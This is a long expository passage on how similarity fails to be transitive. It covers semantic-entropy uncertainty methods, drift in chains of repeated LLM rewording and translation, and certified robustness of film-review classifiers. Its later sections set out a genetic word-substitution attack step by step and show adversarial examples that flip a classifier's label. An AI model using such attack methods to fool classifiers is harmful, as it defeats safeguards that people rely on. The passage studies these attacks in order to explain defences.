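The method still works well overall. Farquhar and colleagues used the stricter rule to predict wrong answers in 30 combinations of models and question sets. On average, a random correct answer had a 79.0 per cent chance of receiving a higher confidence score than a random wrong one, compared with 69.1 per cent for entropy without grouping. Many of the questions have short factual answers, such as the name of a country, which leave little room for intermediate cases.

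### Noise, partial membership and no groups

Much of the later work still assumes transitivity. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) classifies methods of this kind and describes those that group answers as using a symmetric and transitive relation.

Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, notes that sorting texts into separate groups requires an equivalence relation. Liu treats failures of transitivity as mistakes by the language model that judges the pairs. Liu assumes that each text belongs to one true group, and that the language model links two texts with one probability if they share a group and another if they do not. Spectral clustering, which looks for parts of a network with many links inside and few between them, then recovers the groups. Liu proves that under certain conditions the estimated entropy approaches the true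 value as the number of texts grows.

This corrects random errors and removes the dependence on order, but it assumes that true groups exist. If three answers give a town's population as "around 9,000", "around 10,000" and "around 11,000", a careful judge might consistently accept both neighbouring pairs as equivalent and reject the outer pair. No grouping fits all three of those judgments, so collecting more of them would not reveal a correct one.

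Sorting answers by hand does not solve the problem either, since a person also has to put each answer in some group. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic groupings with a person's. Two-way entailment and DBSCAN, which groups embeddings, scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on three measures of agreement, where 1 is a perfect match. DBSCAN lets a group grow along a chain from point to point as long as the points are dense enough, much like a transitive closure, while the entailment method stops at one step from the first member.

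*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups embeddings around their most central member, so the result depends less on which answer came first, though every answer still belongs to exactly one group. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) first forms groups by average similarity, then gives each answer a share in every group according to how close it is to that group's centre. "Around 10,000" could then belong half to one group and half to another. These groups overlap like the groups of coffees, but membership is a matter of degree.

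Other methods don't sort answers into groups. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) averages the cosine similarity of all pairs of answers. Kernel language entropy, as described in *SENECA* (2026), gives each pair a weight by adding a score for each direction: 1 for entailment, 0.5 for a neutral verdict and 0 for a contradiction. "In 1998" has a weight of 1.5 with either of the two dates, while the dates have a weight of 0 with each other. The method then computes an entropy from the weights of all pairs, without having to group "in 1998" with one date or the other.

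A related method that Hoche and colleagues describe puts the similarities of all pairs in a square table and computes the entropy from the table's eigenvalues, which measure how widely the answers spread over independent directions. Suppose that three answers form a chain in which A and B have a similarity of 0.7, B and C also 0.7, and A and C 0. Dividing the eigenvalues by 3 makes them add up to 1 and gives an entropy of 0.66, compared with 0 for three identical answers and 1.10 for three unrelated ones. The order of the answers doesn't affect the entropy.

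Hoche and colleagues argue that how pairs of answers are compared now matters more than how those comparisons are used afterwards. They found that entailment programs often fail to match a short answer with a longer one that gives the same fact, so they trained an encoder that reads the question together with each answer. The training data are a language model's own answers, with any two correct answers to a question treated as equivalent and any correct and incorrect answer as different. Using this encoder in existing methods improved the results in 120 of 126 tests.

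Reading the question also deals with part of Tversky's problem, because it fixes the respect in which the answers should be similar. If a question asks for one fact, "gives the same fact" is another case of F(x) = F(y) and therefore transitive. This relation is harder to apply when answers differ in precision. If the true date is 1 October 1998, a marker might accept both "in 1998" and "on 1 October 1998" and reject "on 3 March 1998". Training would then pull "in 1998" towards the October date and push it away from the March date, although it is equally consistent with both.

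## Texts that language models reword again and again

When a language model rewords a text and then keeps rewording its own output, the versions form a chain of edits. Researchers can run the chain for hundreds of rounds and compare each version with the previous one and with the original. In most of the experiments below, the model sees only the latest version in each round.

*Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) follows models as they revise an answer over 12 turns, and gives a formula for each comparison. In these formulas, V(t) is the embedding of the version at turn t, and cos is cosine similarity.

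- Drift from the origin: 1 − cos(V(1), V(t))
- Volatility, or change since the previous turn: 1 − cos(V(t − 1), V(t))

Two chains can have the same volatility and very different drift. Suppose each round turns the embedding by 10 degrees, which gives a volatility of 0.015. If every turn is in the same direction, the tenth version is at right angles to the first, and the drift is 1. If the embedding swings back and forth between two positions, the drift never exceeds 0.015. Comparing only neighbouring versions cannot distinguish these chains.

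### A lorry becomes a bus

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), Mohamed, Geng and colleagues had models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. They used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and 150 documents each from collections of book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. They instructed the models to preserve all the original meaning. When Llama repeatedly translated one news story into Thai and back, the role of the sum of 50,000 in the story changed several times.

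| Round | What happens | What the 50,000 is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Slabs fall off a lorry and write off a passing car | The car's value, in pounds |
| 2 | A stone slab falls off a lorry and damages a passing car | The car's value or the damage, in pounds |
| 10 | A large rock comes off a bus and forces cars off the road | The bus's fine, in dollars |
| 50 | A large rock hits a bus and causes an explosion | The bus's compensation, in dollars |
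| 100 | A large rock hits a small car and causes an explosion | The car's compensation, in dollars |

Mohamed and colleagues measured the loss by having another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, split each version into small claims and check them against the original. The score is the share of claims the original supports. Chains through French, German and Dutch lost the least, and chains through Thai lost the most. For Llama on news stories, the score's average rate of change was −0.004 through French and −0.018 through Thai. For Mistral it was −0.007 and −0.038. These rates can be used to rank the languages, but they cannot be losses per round over the whole chain, because 100 rounds at 0.038 would lower the score by 3.8, and the score cannot exceed 1.

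Longer routes did more damage. When each round went through both French and Thai, with Llama or Mistral chosen at random for each translation, the score was 0.063 after ten rounds and 0.04 after 100. Adding Chinese and German to each round gave scores of 0.054 and 0.04. The loss levelled off after ten rounds because hardly any supported claims were left. A text can keep changing after that, as the lorry story did between rounds 50 and 100, with almost no effect on the score.

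Meaning can also drift without translation. Mohamed and colleagues had models rephrase 30 news stories in English 100 times in a row, again with instructions to keep the full meaning. The wording quickly moved away from the original, while the share of supported claims fell more steadily and was still falling at the end.

### Two wordings in turn

Other chains stop moving away from the original. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase English texts 15 times in succession. They measured differences in wording by edit distance, the number of characters that must change to turn one text into another, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A single paraphrase differed from its source by about 0.68. But GPT-4o-mini's versions of a sentence differed from the ones it wrote two rounds earlier by only 0.17 on average. For Llama 3 70B,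 the least repetitive model, the figure was 0.40.

The models alternated between two wordings. In one example, GPT-4o-mini wrote in rounds 7 and 9 that the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, "serves as a safeguard" against a majority "dominating the minority". In round 8, it wrote that the filibuster "acts as a protection" against a majority "overpowering the minority".

Wang and colleagues explain this alternation by the reversibility of paraphrasing. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, so a model that rewords B may well return to something like A. They found that consecutive versions became easier to predict from each other as the rounds went on. The alternation continued when they changed the prompt and even when they switched between models. Replacing 5 per cent of each version with synonyms before the next round hardly disturbed it either.

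Similarity to the original fell at the first paraphrase and then, for most models, stayed roughly level. If every step added the same error, similarity would have kept falling through all 15 rounds. The bound of nt from the coffee example still holds but is of little use here, because a chain that alternates between two wordings gets no further from its start in 1,000 rounds than in two.

But a score can stay level while a text's meaning changes in ways that matter. One text that Wang and colleagues used praises Australia and says that goods from all over the world "are made right here on our shores". After one paraphrase they "are available right here", and no later version in the sample says that Australians make them. The text's final claim changes more gradually.

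- Original: Australia is the best country in the world.
- Round 2: It is "truly the best place in the world".
- Round 3: It is "undoubtedly one of the finest places in the world".
- Round 5: It is "truly one of the most remarkable places in the world".
- Round 6: It is "indeed one of the most extraordinary places in the world".

The claim that Australia is the best disappears between rounds 2 and 3. Later rewordings change only the adjective. The model's input no longer includes the original, so nothing prompts it to restore the stronger claim.

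### When the model picks words at random

Whether a chain settles depends partly on how the model chooses words. In greedy decoding, the model always takes the most probable next word. It can also draw words at random in proportion to their probability, with a setting called temperature controlling how often the less probable words come up.

With greedy decoding, the same input should always give the same output, so if a sentence recurs in a chain of rewordings, everything after it repeats too. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) found in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* that greedy chains usually returned to an earlier sentence within a few rounds. Starting from "We begin with a prologue", the model Qwen2.5-7B replaced *begin* with *start* in one round and changed it back in the next.

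When the model's word choice was partly random, many chains kept producing new sentences. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rephrase 150 opening sentences from each of three collections 500 times in succession at a temperature of 0.7. A chain of news sentences contained on average 30.7 different sentences after 50 rounds and 162.8 after 500. In each collection, about two-thirds or more of the chains were still producing new sentences in the last 50 rounds, while 5 to 11 per cent had settled on three wordings or fewer.

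New wording doesn't always change the meaning, but it did when Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly reworded a five-word text about a prologue, choosing words at random. By round 2 the prologue "sets the scene", and by round 5 it also "lays the groundwork" for later events. By round 50 the text had grown to 36 words and described the prologue as offering essential background information so that events could unfold "in a logical and coherent way". Most of the added claims are small, and few editors would object to any one of them, but nothing in the original is about whether the plot is coherent.

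Geng and colleagues define similarity both to the previous version and to the original, but they plot only similarity to the previous version. In a chain like this one, that measure can stay high while the text accumulates claims. *ConvoDrift* (2026), a collection of conversations whose prompts ask for changes of tone, reports both measures. The average cosine similarity was 0.899 between adjacent versions and 0.890 between each version and a fixed anchor text.

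Two steps of this size, even at right angles to each other, would lower the similarity to about 0.81, so the versions seem to cluster around the anchor instead of moving steadily away from it. One possible reason is that a model in a conversation can usually see earlier versions as well as the latest.

### Ten round trips through a document

People also give models longer jobs, such as reorganising accounts or converting a recipe. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields of work. Each task had an instruction and its reverse. For example, a model would split an accounting ledger into one file per expense category, then merge the files back in date order in a separate session. A perfect model would recover the original ledger, so any difference is an error.

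After each such round trip, a program compared the document with the original. It scored recipes, for instance, on their ingredients, steps and tips. Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g did not lower the score, but writing 800 g lowered it a lot.

The table gives average scores out of 100 for five of the models. The last two columns are projections from the first round trip. One assumes that the score falls by the same number of points in every round trip, and the other that it falls by the same proportion.

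| Model | After 1 round trip | After 5 | After 10 | Projected, same points lost | Projected, same share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 68 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 42 | 55 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 43 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 11 | 39 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 15 | 41 |

The loss slows down, since all five models did better than either projection, but it does not stop. In a longer test of 50 round trips, GPT 5.4 fell from 72.9 after ten to 58.7 at the end, and none of the four models tested levelled off. The score after one round trip is also a poor guide to the score after ten. GPT 5 started slightly ahead of Kimi K2.5 and finished almost 16 points behind.

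Many round trips were almost perfect, but a few lost 10 to 30 points or more at once. Laban and colleagues attribute about 80 per cent of the total loss to round trips that lost at least 10 points, although the averages suggest that each round does a little damage. With GPT 5.4, 13.9 per cent of the chains had a loss that large in the first round trip, and 55.2 per cent had one by the tenth. If the risk had stayed at 13.9 per cent throughout, 78 per cent would have had one. Perhaps the risk fell because the documents that survived the early rounds were easier to edit.

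Most of the loss in these documents comes from steps that were not small, unlike the steps that took the sentences about the manager from *unhappy* to *furious*. Somebody who carefully compared each version with the one before could have caught these larger steps.

### Changes in the same direction

Small changes add up if they tend to go the same way. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) measures how much models alter the certainty expressed in a text. Over five rewrites, with each model working on its own output, the distortion grew under every condition tested. It was strong with one version of Claude 4.5 and weak with GPT-5.4-nano. Going by the title, such a chain might run from "The drug may reduce pain" to "The drug can reduce pain" to "The drug reduces pain".

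A shared direction can appear after a single revision. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares essays that people revised with the same essays revised by GPT-5-mini. The model's revisions moved the embeddings further than people's did, and mostly in the same direction, even when the instructions asked for minimal edits. People's revisions went in more varied directions. In the coffee example, the model's revisions are like always adding sugar, while people's are more like tossing a coin to decide whether to add or remove it.

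Steps in the same direction need not go on forever. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 rounds from 20 starting texts, and looked for values to which the texts converged, which they call attractors. For a property such as how positive a text sounds, on a scale from −1 to 1, they fitted a line:

final value = I + s × initial value

If I is 0 and s is 1, the chain leaves the property unchanged. If s is 0, every text ends at the same value, wherever it started. If I is 0.4 and s is 0.2, a very negative text at −0.8 ends at 0.24, a very positive one at 0.8 ends at 0.56, and a text at 0.5 stays where it is.

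Perez and colleagues found stronger attraction when they asked models to take inspiration from a text or continue it than when they asked them to rephrase it without changing its meaning. Attraction was also stronger for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language) than for length. So a chain of rewordings can lose less meaning than the sum of its steps would allow and still do harm by making texts that started far apart more alike. If a hostile review and a friendly one ever ended in the same bland wording, joining their chains there would connect the originals by small steps, as the dictionary chains connect *good* and *bad*.

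### Lower temperatures and stricter instructions

Mohamed and colleagues had Llama repeatedly translate 30 news stories into French and back, and tested two remedies, one of which was lowering the temperature. At a temperature close to zero, the share of supported claims dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, while at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. One story was about fines for the English and Irish football associations after fans booed the national anthems before a match. Its versions after 100 rounds differ in what happened to the anthems.

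| Temperature | Reason for the fines |
|---|---|
| Almost 0 | Somebody booed the anthems |
| 0.25 | Somebody booed the anthems |
| 0.5 | Somebody insulted the anthems |
| 0.75 | Somebody found the anthems offensive |
| 1 | Unspecified incidents before the match |

At 0.75 the text blames the anthems instead of the crowd. The other remedy was a stricter prompt that told the model not to add, omit or modify any detail. It preserved more of the original than the standard prompt did, and a bare request to translate preserved less.

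Both remedies limit the loss at each step, so they also show how much of the measured drift comes from the experimental set-up. The main translation experiments used the models' default temperatures. A model told to paraphrase must also change the text every round, even when the text is already good. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for more varied vocabulary and sentence structure, the alternation between two wordings became weaker.

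The age of the models matters too. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were small even when Mohamed and colleagues tested them. In the document tests, GPT-4o scored 14.7 after ten round trips, while GPT 5.4, from 16 months later, scored 71.5. GPT 5.4 scored about three points lower, 68.3, when it had tools for editing files and running code. It did better on shorter documents, scoring 91.4 on those of about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 59.9 on those of about 10,000.

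### Checking every version against the original

Another possible remedy is to accept a new version only if its distance from the original is below a set limit, much as Farquhar and colleagues compare each answer with the first member of its group. This keeps drift within the limit however long the chain is, which checking each version only against the previous one cannot guarantee. A program that replaces words in its own altered text can also use either check.

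Mohamed et al., Wang et al. and Laban et al. all compare versions with the original to measure what was lost. They do not report an experiment that rejects a version too far from the original and tries again. Such a chain might often get stuck near the limit, because any further step away from the original would be rejected. The model could then reword the original again, but that would produce a series of single steps instead of a chain.

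The check also needs a reliable judge. Laban and colleagues compared several general-purpose measures with their own scoring programs on 9,851 documents. The best measure was GPT 5.4, prompted to rate how similar each pair was in meaning. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the programs' scores, where 1 would mean that both ranked the documents in the same order. The correlation fell to 0.47 among documents whose length had changed by no more than 20 per cent. Model judges and embeddings tended to rate damaged documents too highly because they still looked like the originals, while measures that compare characters scored harmless rewording too low.

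These errors also affect the evidence on drift. The similarity of 0.89 in *ConvoDrift* comes from embeddings, and a general-purpose encoder gave almost the same figure, 0.91, to pairs of answers that differed in their key fact. The score that Mohamed and colleagues used has a different weakness. It checks the claims that a version makes but ignores omissions, so a version that says only that a lorry driver was fined would score 1, even without the slabs, the bend and the car.

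Laban and colleagues' scoring programs avoid many of these errors because they are designed around what matters in each kind of document. They can parse a recipe into ingredients and quantities, and a ledger into payments. Such a program is harder to write for an essay, whose meaning may depend on whether somebody is *careful* or *cautious*.

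## A film review in which every word may be replaced

Comparing each version with the original, instead of the previous version, keeps a chain of rewordings from drifting in meaning. Jia and colleagues needed the same precaution when trying to build text classifiers that an attacker could not fool by swapping words for similar ones. Their main test used IMDB film reviews, which the classifier had to label positive or negative. For about three-quarters of the reviews, they could prove that the classifier would give the right label no matter which words, or how many, the attacker replaced with similar ones. Such a proof, called a certificate, holds only for the altered texts the attacker is allowed to produce, called the perturbation set, so what the result means depends heavily on how they chose that set.

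### Sixty versions of six words

Jia and colleagues illustrate the set with a review that contains the phrase "made one of the best films". Three of its six words have alternatives.

| Word in the review | Words allowed in its place |
|---|---|
| made | made, accomplished, delivered |
| best | best, better, finest, nicest, good |
| films | films, movies, film, cinema |

Each list is a substitution set that includes the original word. The perturbation set contains every combination, so this phrase has 3 × 5 × 4 = 60 versions. In the illustration, an ordinary classifier labels the original positive but "delivered one of the better movies" negative.

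Two filters produce the lists. The first allows only a word's nearest neighbours, up to eight, chosen as in the test that put 19,122 words into one class. Because of this limit, the relation need not be symmetric. If *good* has many close neighbours, it can be among the eight nearest to *best* without *best* being among the eight nearest to *good*.

The second filter uses a language model to estimate the probability of the word and up to six words on either side, first with the original word and then with the replacement. It removes the replacement if the logarithm of the probability falls by more than 5. If these are natural logarithms, a replacement can make the passage up to 148 times less probable and still stay on the list. The filter scores each replacement with the rest of the review unchanged, so it never scores "delivered one of the better movies" as a whole.

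Half the reviews have at least 10³¹ versions, and one has 10²⁷¹. Since no word has more than nine options, a review with 10³¹ versions must have at least 33 replaceable words, and the one with 10²⁷¹ must have at least 284. A computer checking a billion versions a second would take about 300 trillion years to check 10³¹.

### A search that judged its own edits

Jia and colleagues adapted their lists from an attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018). The attack uses a genetic algorithm, a search that gradually improves a set of candidates. It starts with 60 copies of a review, each with one word replaced, and runs for up to 20 rounds. It makes each new candidate as follows.

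1. Pick two of the current versions, favouring those that bring the classifier closest to a wrong answer.
2. Build a new version by taking each word from one of the two at random.
3. Pick a word in the new version and find up to eight neighbours within a distance of 0.5. Keep the four that best fit the surrounding words, and insert the one that pushes the classifier furthest towards the wrong answer.

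An attack limited to changing 20 per cent of a review's words made a neural network mislabel 97 per cent of 1,000 film reviews that the network had originally labelled correctly. It changed 14.7 per cent of the words on average. In one review, "terrible acting, terrible plot" became "horrific acting, horrific plot". Together with three other replacements, this changed the network's label from negative to positive.

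The third step causes the problem because it works on the current version, not the original. If the search has replaced *clever* with *cunning* and picks the same word again, it looks up the neighbours of *cunning*, and could move to *sly* and then to *furtive*. Each replacement is within 0.5 of the last, but after three of them the word can be up to 1.5 from the original. The 20 per cent limit doesn't prevent this, because a word that has changed three times still counts as one changed word.

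Jia and colleagues call the result semantic drift. They also object that the search checks whether a replacement fits with words it has already changed, so one change can allow or rule out another. The texts an attacker can reach then depend on the order of the changes, which makes the full set hard to specify and hard to prove anything about.

They fixed this by computing each word's list of neighbours once, from the original review, and forbidding a second replacement of the same word. *Clever* can then become *cunning*, or *sly* if that is also one of its own neighbours, but it cannot reach *furtive* through either. They also replaced the slow language model, which looked at only one word on each side, with a faster one that uses more of the surrounding text.

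### The same choice as a setting

TextAttack, a software library that implements published attacks, has a setting named "compare_against_original". By default the setting is true and the library compares each new version with the original text, but if it is false, the library compares each new version with the previous one.

The appendix to the *TextAttack* paper (2020) lists the settings for Alzantot and colleagues' attack. The attack compares each new version of the text with the previous version for word distance and the language model, but with the original for the 20 per cent limit. These settings match the attack that Jia and colleagues criticised. But the TextAttack library's code for the attack also forbids modifying the same word twice, a rule that Alzantot and colleagues do not mention in describing their algorithm.

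With that rule against repeats in place, the setting should make no difference to the distance check, since an unedited word is the same in the original and in the previous version. Running the recipe will therefore show no drift at a single word. The setting still matters for the language model, because the surrounding words it reads may have changed. TextAttack's recipe for another genetic attack, by Xiaosen Wang, Hao Jin and Kun He, does not import the rule, so only a comparison with the original could keep a word from drifting there.

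### Boxes around words

When the lists are fixed in advance, the attacker has a definite set of texts to choose from, but the set is still far too large to search. Jia and colleagues therefore used interval bound propagation, which other researchers had developed for image classifiers. A classifier turns each word into a vector and does arithmetic on the vectors. The method replaces every number in this arithmetic with a range that must contain it, whichever words the attacker chooses.

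As a toy example, suppose a review consists of the two words "best films", each word has two alternatives, and each word vector has only two numbers.

| Word | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| best | 3 | 1 |
| better | 2 | 1 |
| finest | 3 | 0 |
| films | 1 | 1 |
| movies | 0 | 1 |
| film | 1 | 2 |

The classifier adds the vectors of the two words to get totals a and b. It then computes p = a − b, or 0 if that is negative, and q = a + b. The score is p + q − 2, and a score above 0 means a positive review. For "best films", a is 4 and b is 2, so p is 2, q is 6 and the score is 6.

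With ranges in place of numbers, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Draw a box around each list. The first word's numbers lie between 2 and 3 and between 0 and 1. The second word's lie between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2.
2. Add the ranges. The total a lies between 2 and 4, and b between 1 and 3.
3. Compute p and q. The lowest possible a − b is 2 − 3 = −1 and the highest is 4 − 1 = 3, so p lies between 0 and 3 once 0 has replaced the negative values. The sum q lies between 3 and 7.
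4. Compute the score. It lies between 0 + 3 − 2 = 1 and 3 + 7 − 2 = 8.

The score is at least 1, so the classifier labels all nine versions positive. This guarantee is the certificate. The boxes in step 1 contain every word on the lists, and each later range contains the true value whenever the ranges before it do, so the certificate covers every combination and there is no need to find the worst one. The work grows with the sum of the list lengths rather than their product. A review with 100 replaceable words and nine options for each has about 10⁹⁵ versions, but the method only looks up 900 word vectors and does the arithmetic once with ranges.

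The computed ranges can be wider than the true ranges of scores. The nine versions score between 2 and 6, but the computed range is 1 to 8. This is partly because the first word's box includes the point (2, 0), which is no word's vector, and partly because step 4 combines the lowest p, which requires a high b, with the lowest q, which requires a low b. If the classifier subtracted 3.5 at the end instead of 2, the nine true scores would run from 0.5 to 4.5, all positive, but the computed range would run from −0.5 to 6.5 and there would be no certificate. A missing certificate therefore doesn't show that an attacker can succeed.

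Other kinds of network also multiply ranges together, and Jia and colleagues worked out the rule for that. The smallest and largest products always come from the ends of the ranges, so four multiplications are enough to find them. If one number lies between −1 and 2 and another between 3 and 4, the four products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the result lies between −4 and 8.

### Training on the worst case

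Drawing boxes around an ordinary classifier's words proves almost nothing, because the ranges grow too wide as they pass through the network. Jia and colleagues therefore trained a network to reduce a mixture of the usual error on each review and the largest error that the ranges allowed, with a weight of up to 0.8 on the second. They began with the boxes shrunk to single points and gradually enlarged them to full size.

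They also let the network learn to transform its word vectors before drawing the boxes, so that groups of similar words could take shapes that a box fits closely. Without this step, the best network they tried got certificates for at most 52.2 per cent of the reviews.

The table gives results from 2019 for 1,000 test reviews. The classifier is a small convolutional network, which processes short runs of neighbouring words. The attack is a version of the genetic search that follows the repaired rules.

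| Training | Correct after the attack (%) | Certified correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| Normal, with random variants of each review added | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| On worst-case ranges | 75.0 | 74.2 |

The search can miss a harmful version, so the share of reviews that survive it is an upper limit on the true share. The certified figure is a lower limit. For the last classifier, the true share is between 74.2 and 75.0 per cent, a narrow range for sets of this size. Computing the 1,000 certificates took five seconds, while the attack on the same reviews took over three hours.

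Robust training lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews to 81 per cent, from 89 per cent with normal training. The robust network was right on only 86 per cent of the reviews it had trained on, so it had not simply memorised them. Jia and colleagues suggest that the replacements add a lot of noise, or that better optimisation or tighter ranges would help.

Another possible cause is that the substitution sets conflict. Suppose *fair* is a listed substitute for both *decent* and *mediocre*. To be certified on the positive review "a decent film", a classifier must call "a fair film" positive. To be certified on the negative review "a mediocre film", it must call "a fair film" negative. It cannot do both, even if *decent* and *mediocre* are not listed as substitutes for each other. Two long reviews will almost never have an identical version in common, but a classifier that relies on a few telling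 words faces much the same conflict.

A network could also have earned certificates by relying on words outside the 50,000-word vocabulary, which had no alternatives, and ignoring the rest. To prevent this, Jia and colleagues deleted such words from the film reviews before giving them to the network.

### Sixteen changes to a short review

The repair keeps each replacement close in meaning to the original word, but the attacker can still replace every word in the review. In the terms used for the job reference, it rules out a chain at any one place in the text but permits a stack across all the places. Even if differences in meaning add up without compounding, replacing 33 words could move a review 33 times as far from the original as replacing one.

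Jia and colleagues describe a review in which the attack changed 15 words. In one part, "The creature looked very cheesy" became "The creature seemed supremely dorky". Replacing *looked* with *seemed* is harmless, and *supremely* is only a little stronger than *very*. But *cheesy* suggests that the monster is a cheap special effect, while *dorky* suggests that it is socially awkward.

The paper's appendix shows whole reviews before and after the attack. In one, a fan's review of a Jim Carrey film, the attack replaced 16 of about 57 words.

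| Original | After the attack |
|---|---|
| Jim Carrey shines in this beautiful movie | Jim Carrey stars in this handsome movie |
| I thought it was incredible | I figured it was unthinkable |
| I can't wait till this comes out | I couldn't wait unless this comes out |
| in theaters so many times | in theatres too many time |

The normally trained network was fully confident that the original review was positive, but it misclassified the altered version. Most readers would probably still call the altered version positive, because the writer says this is one of their favourite films. But the compliment to Carrey is gone, and a fan who went to see the film *so* many times now seems to regret it.

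Some of the damage in these examples comes from single bad replacements rather than stacking. In another review, for example, "some of the worst writing" became "some of the toughest writing". The search is also designed to find versions that fool the classifier, which need not be the ones that stray furthest in meaning, so the examples don't show how far a version in the set can go.

Alzantot and colleagues argued that attacks on image classifiers can change every pixel slightly without anyone noticing, but that every change to a text is visible. They thought it a mistake to assume that a reader would not notice if nearby words replaced every word, which is partly why their search tried to change few words and had the limit of 20 per cent. Jia and colleagues compare their own set to the one used for images, since the attacker can change each word by a small amount. Their definition ended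 drift at single words, but it also dropped the limit on the number of changes, which had kept stacks small.

TextAttack's recipe for Jia and colleagues' attack restores the 20 per cent limit, so it searches a smaller set than the certificates cover. It could not have produced the version of the Carrey review above, which changes 28 per cent of the words.

Training on worst-case ranges changed what the attack could achieve. Against the normally trained network, the attack sometimes needed only a couple of replacements and sometimes many. Against the robust network, it either succeeded after a couple or failed. That is an impressive defence against stacks, provided the right answer is the same for every version in the set.

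### Growth bounds, 2025 and 2026

Later methods use a different proof but the same set of allowed replacements. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, July 2025) again allows every word to be replaced by any of its eight nearest neighbours within a distance of 0.5, in any combination. A follow-up, *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, June 2026), does the same.

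Bouri and Saoud's method uses a growth bound matrix. Each entry M is the fastest rate at which one of the network's outputs can change as one of its input numbers changes. If the attacker changes the input numbers by δ₁, δ₂ and so on, an output can change by at most

M₁|δ₁| + M₂|δ₂| + …

For example, with rates of 0.5 and 2 and changes of 0.4 and 0.1, the output moves by at most 0.5 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4. This is the coffee drinker's bound with a separate weight for each step. Training penalises the sum of all the rates, so the network becomes less sensitive to any replacement.

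The 2026 method also penalises curvature, which is how fast the rates themselves change. Its bound has the terms above plus half the sum of T|δⱼ||δₖ| over all pairs of changes, where T limits the curvature for that pair. These extra terms describe how two replacements can have a larger effect together than separately. For a given network, the new bound is never tighter than the old one, because it adds a non-negative amount to a limit that already holds. Any benefit must come from the extra penalty's effect on training.

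The formula carefully accounts for interaction between replacements, since *blunt* may affect the classifier more once *cautious* is in the sentence. Oddly, the perturbation set doesn't account for how the replacements interact for a reader. It includes both words because each was acceptable without the other.

The table gives the accuracy that the two papers report for convolutional networks on IMDB reviews. The last column covers three attacks: the genetic search, one that draws its synonyms from WordNet, and one that uses HowNet, a Chinese-English database.

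| Method | Ordinary reviews (%) | Under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds (Jia and colleagues) | 81.7 | 75.9 to 76.0 |
| Growth bound matrix (2025) | 90.2 | 76.3 to 84.3 |
| With curvature penalty (2026) | 79.4 | 80.3 to 92.3 |

The figures under attack in the last row can exceed the accuracy on ordinary reviews because they count only reviews that the network had already labelled correctly. The 2025 experiments used a sample described simply as 1,000 random test reviews. Multiplying the 2026 figures by the accuracy on ordinary reviews makes the rows comparable and gives a range of roughly 64 to 73 per cent, below both of the other rows. The same applies to the second data set, questions from Yahoo! Answers. The 2026 network scored 90.7 per cent under one attack but was right on only 63.3 per cent of the unaltered questions, which gives a product of about 57 per cent, against 67.3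 for the 2025 method.

In their introductions, both papers also describe accuracy under the HowNet attack, 84.3 per cent in one and 90.7 in the other, as "certified robust accuracy". These figures show how often one particular search failed, so they are upper limits on robust accuracy, like the 75.0 per cent in Jia and colleagues' results. The counterpart of the certified 74.2 per cent would be the share of texts for which the growth bounds prove that no version in the set changes the label. The attacks also take many of their words from sources other than the neighbour lists, so some of the texts they try may lie outside the set. Bouri and Saoud themselves point out that attackers need not keep to the list that a certificate assumes.

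### Same label, different meaning

In all this work, a certificate is a proof that the classifier gives one label to every text in the set. The proof would be just as valid if the lists contained words chosen at random. That the label is correct for every text is a separate claim, an assumption built into the definition of the set. Jia and colleagues pair each version of a review with the original review's label, without anyone reading the new version.

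They call the replacements "label-preserving" and say that they chose the lists so that a version is *likely* to be grammatical and to have the same label, which is a much weaker claim than that it has the same meaning. With only two labels, a review can lose a compliment, gain a complaint and still be positive, as the fan's note about Jim Carrey does. In Alzantot and colleagues' test with volunteers, 92.3 per cent of the answers gave altered reviews their original label, though the volunteers rated the similarity of the texts at 2.23 on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different).

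Bouri and Saoud make the stronger claim, writing in their illustration of an attack that replacing words with synonyms changes the classifier's verdict "despite preserving meaning". The 2026 paper defines the same set "to preserve semantic consistency". Neither paper adds anything to the lists that would justify claiming that the replacements preserve meaning rather than just the label.

Even the weaker claim can fail for a stack. Having the same label is transitive, since it is another case of F(x) = F(y), but as with the job reference, nobody has checked the replacements in combination. Suppose a critic writes "a bold, simple and moving film", and the lists allow *brash* for *bold*, *simplistic* for *simple* and *sentimental* for *moving*. Any one of these changes leaves the sentence more praise than blame, but all three together produce "a brash, simplistic and sentimental film", which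 is a negative review.

A certificate for the original sentence would guarantee that the classifier labels this version positive, and certified accuracy would count that as a success. A classifier that correctly labeled this version negative would lose its certificate for the original sentence.

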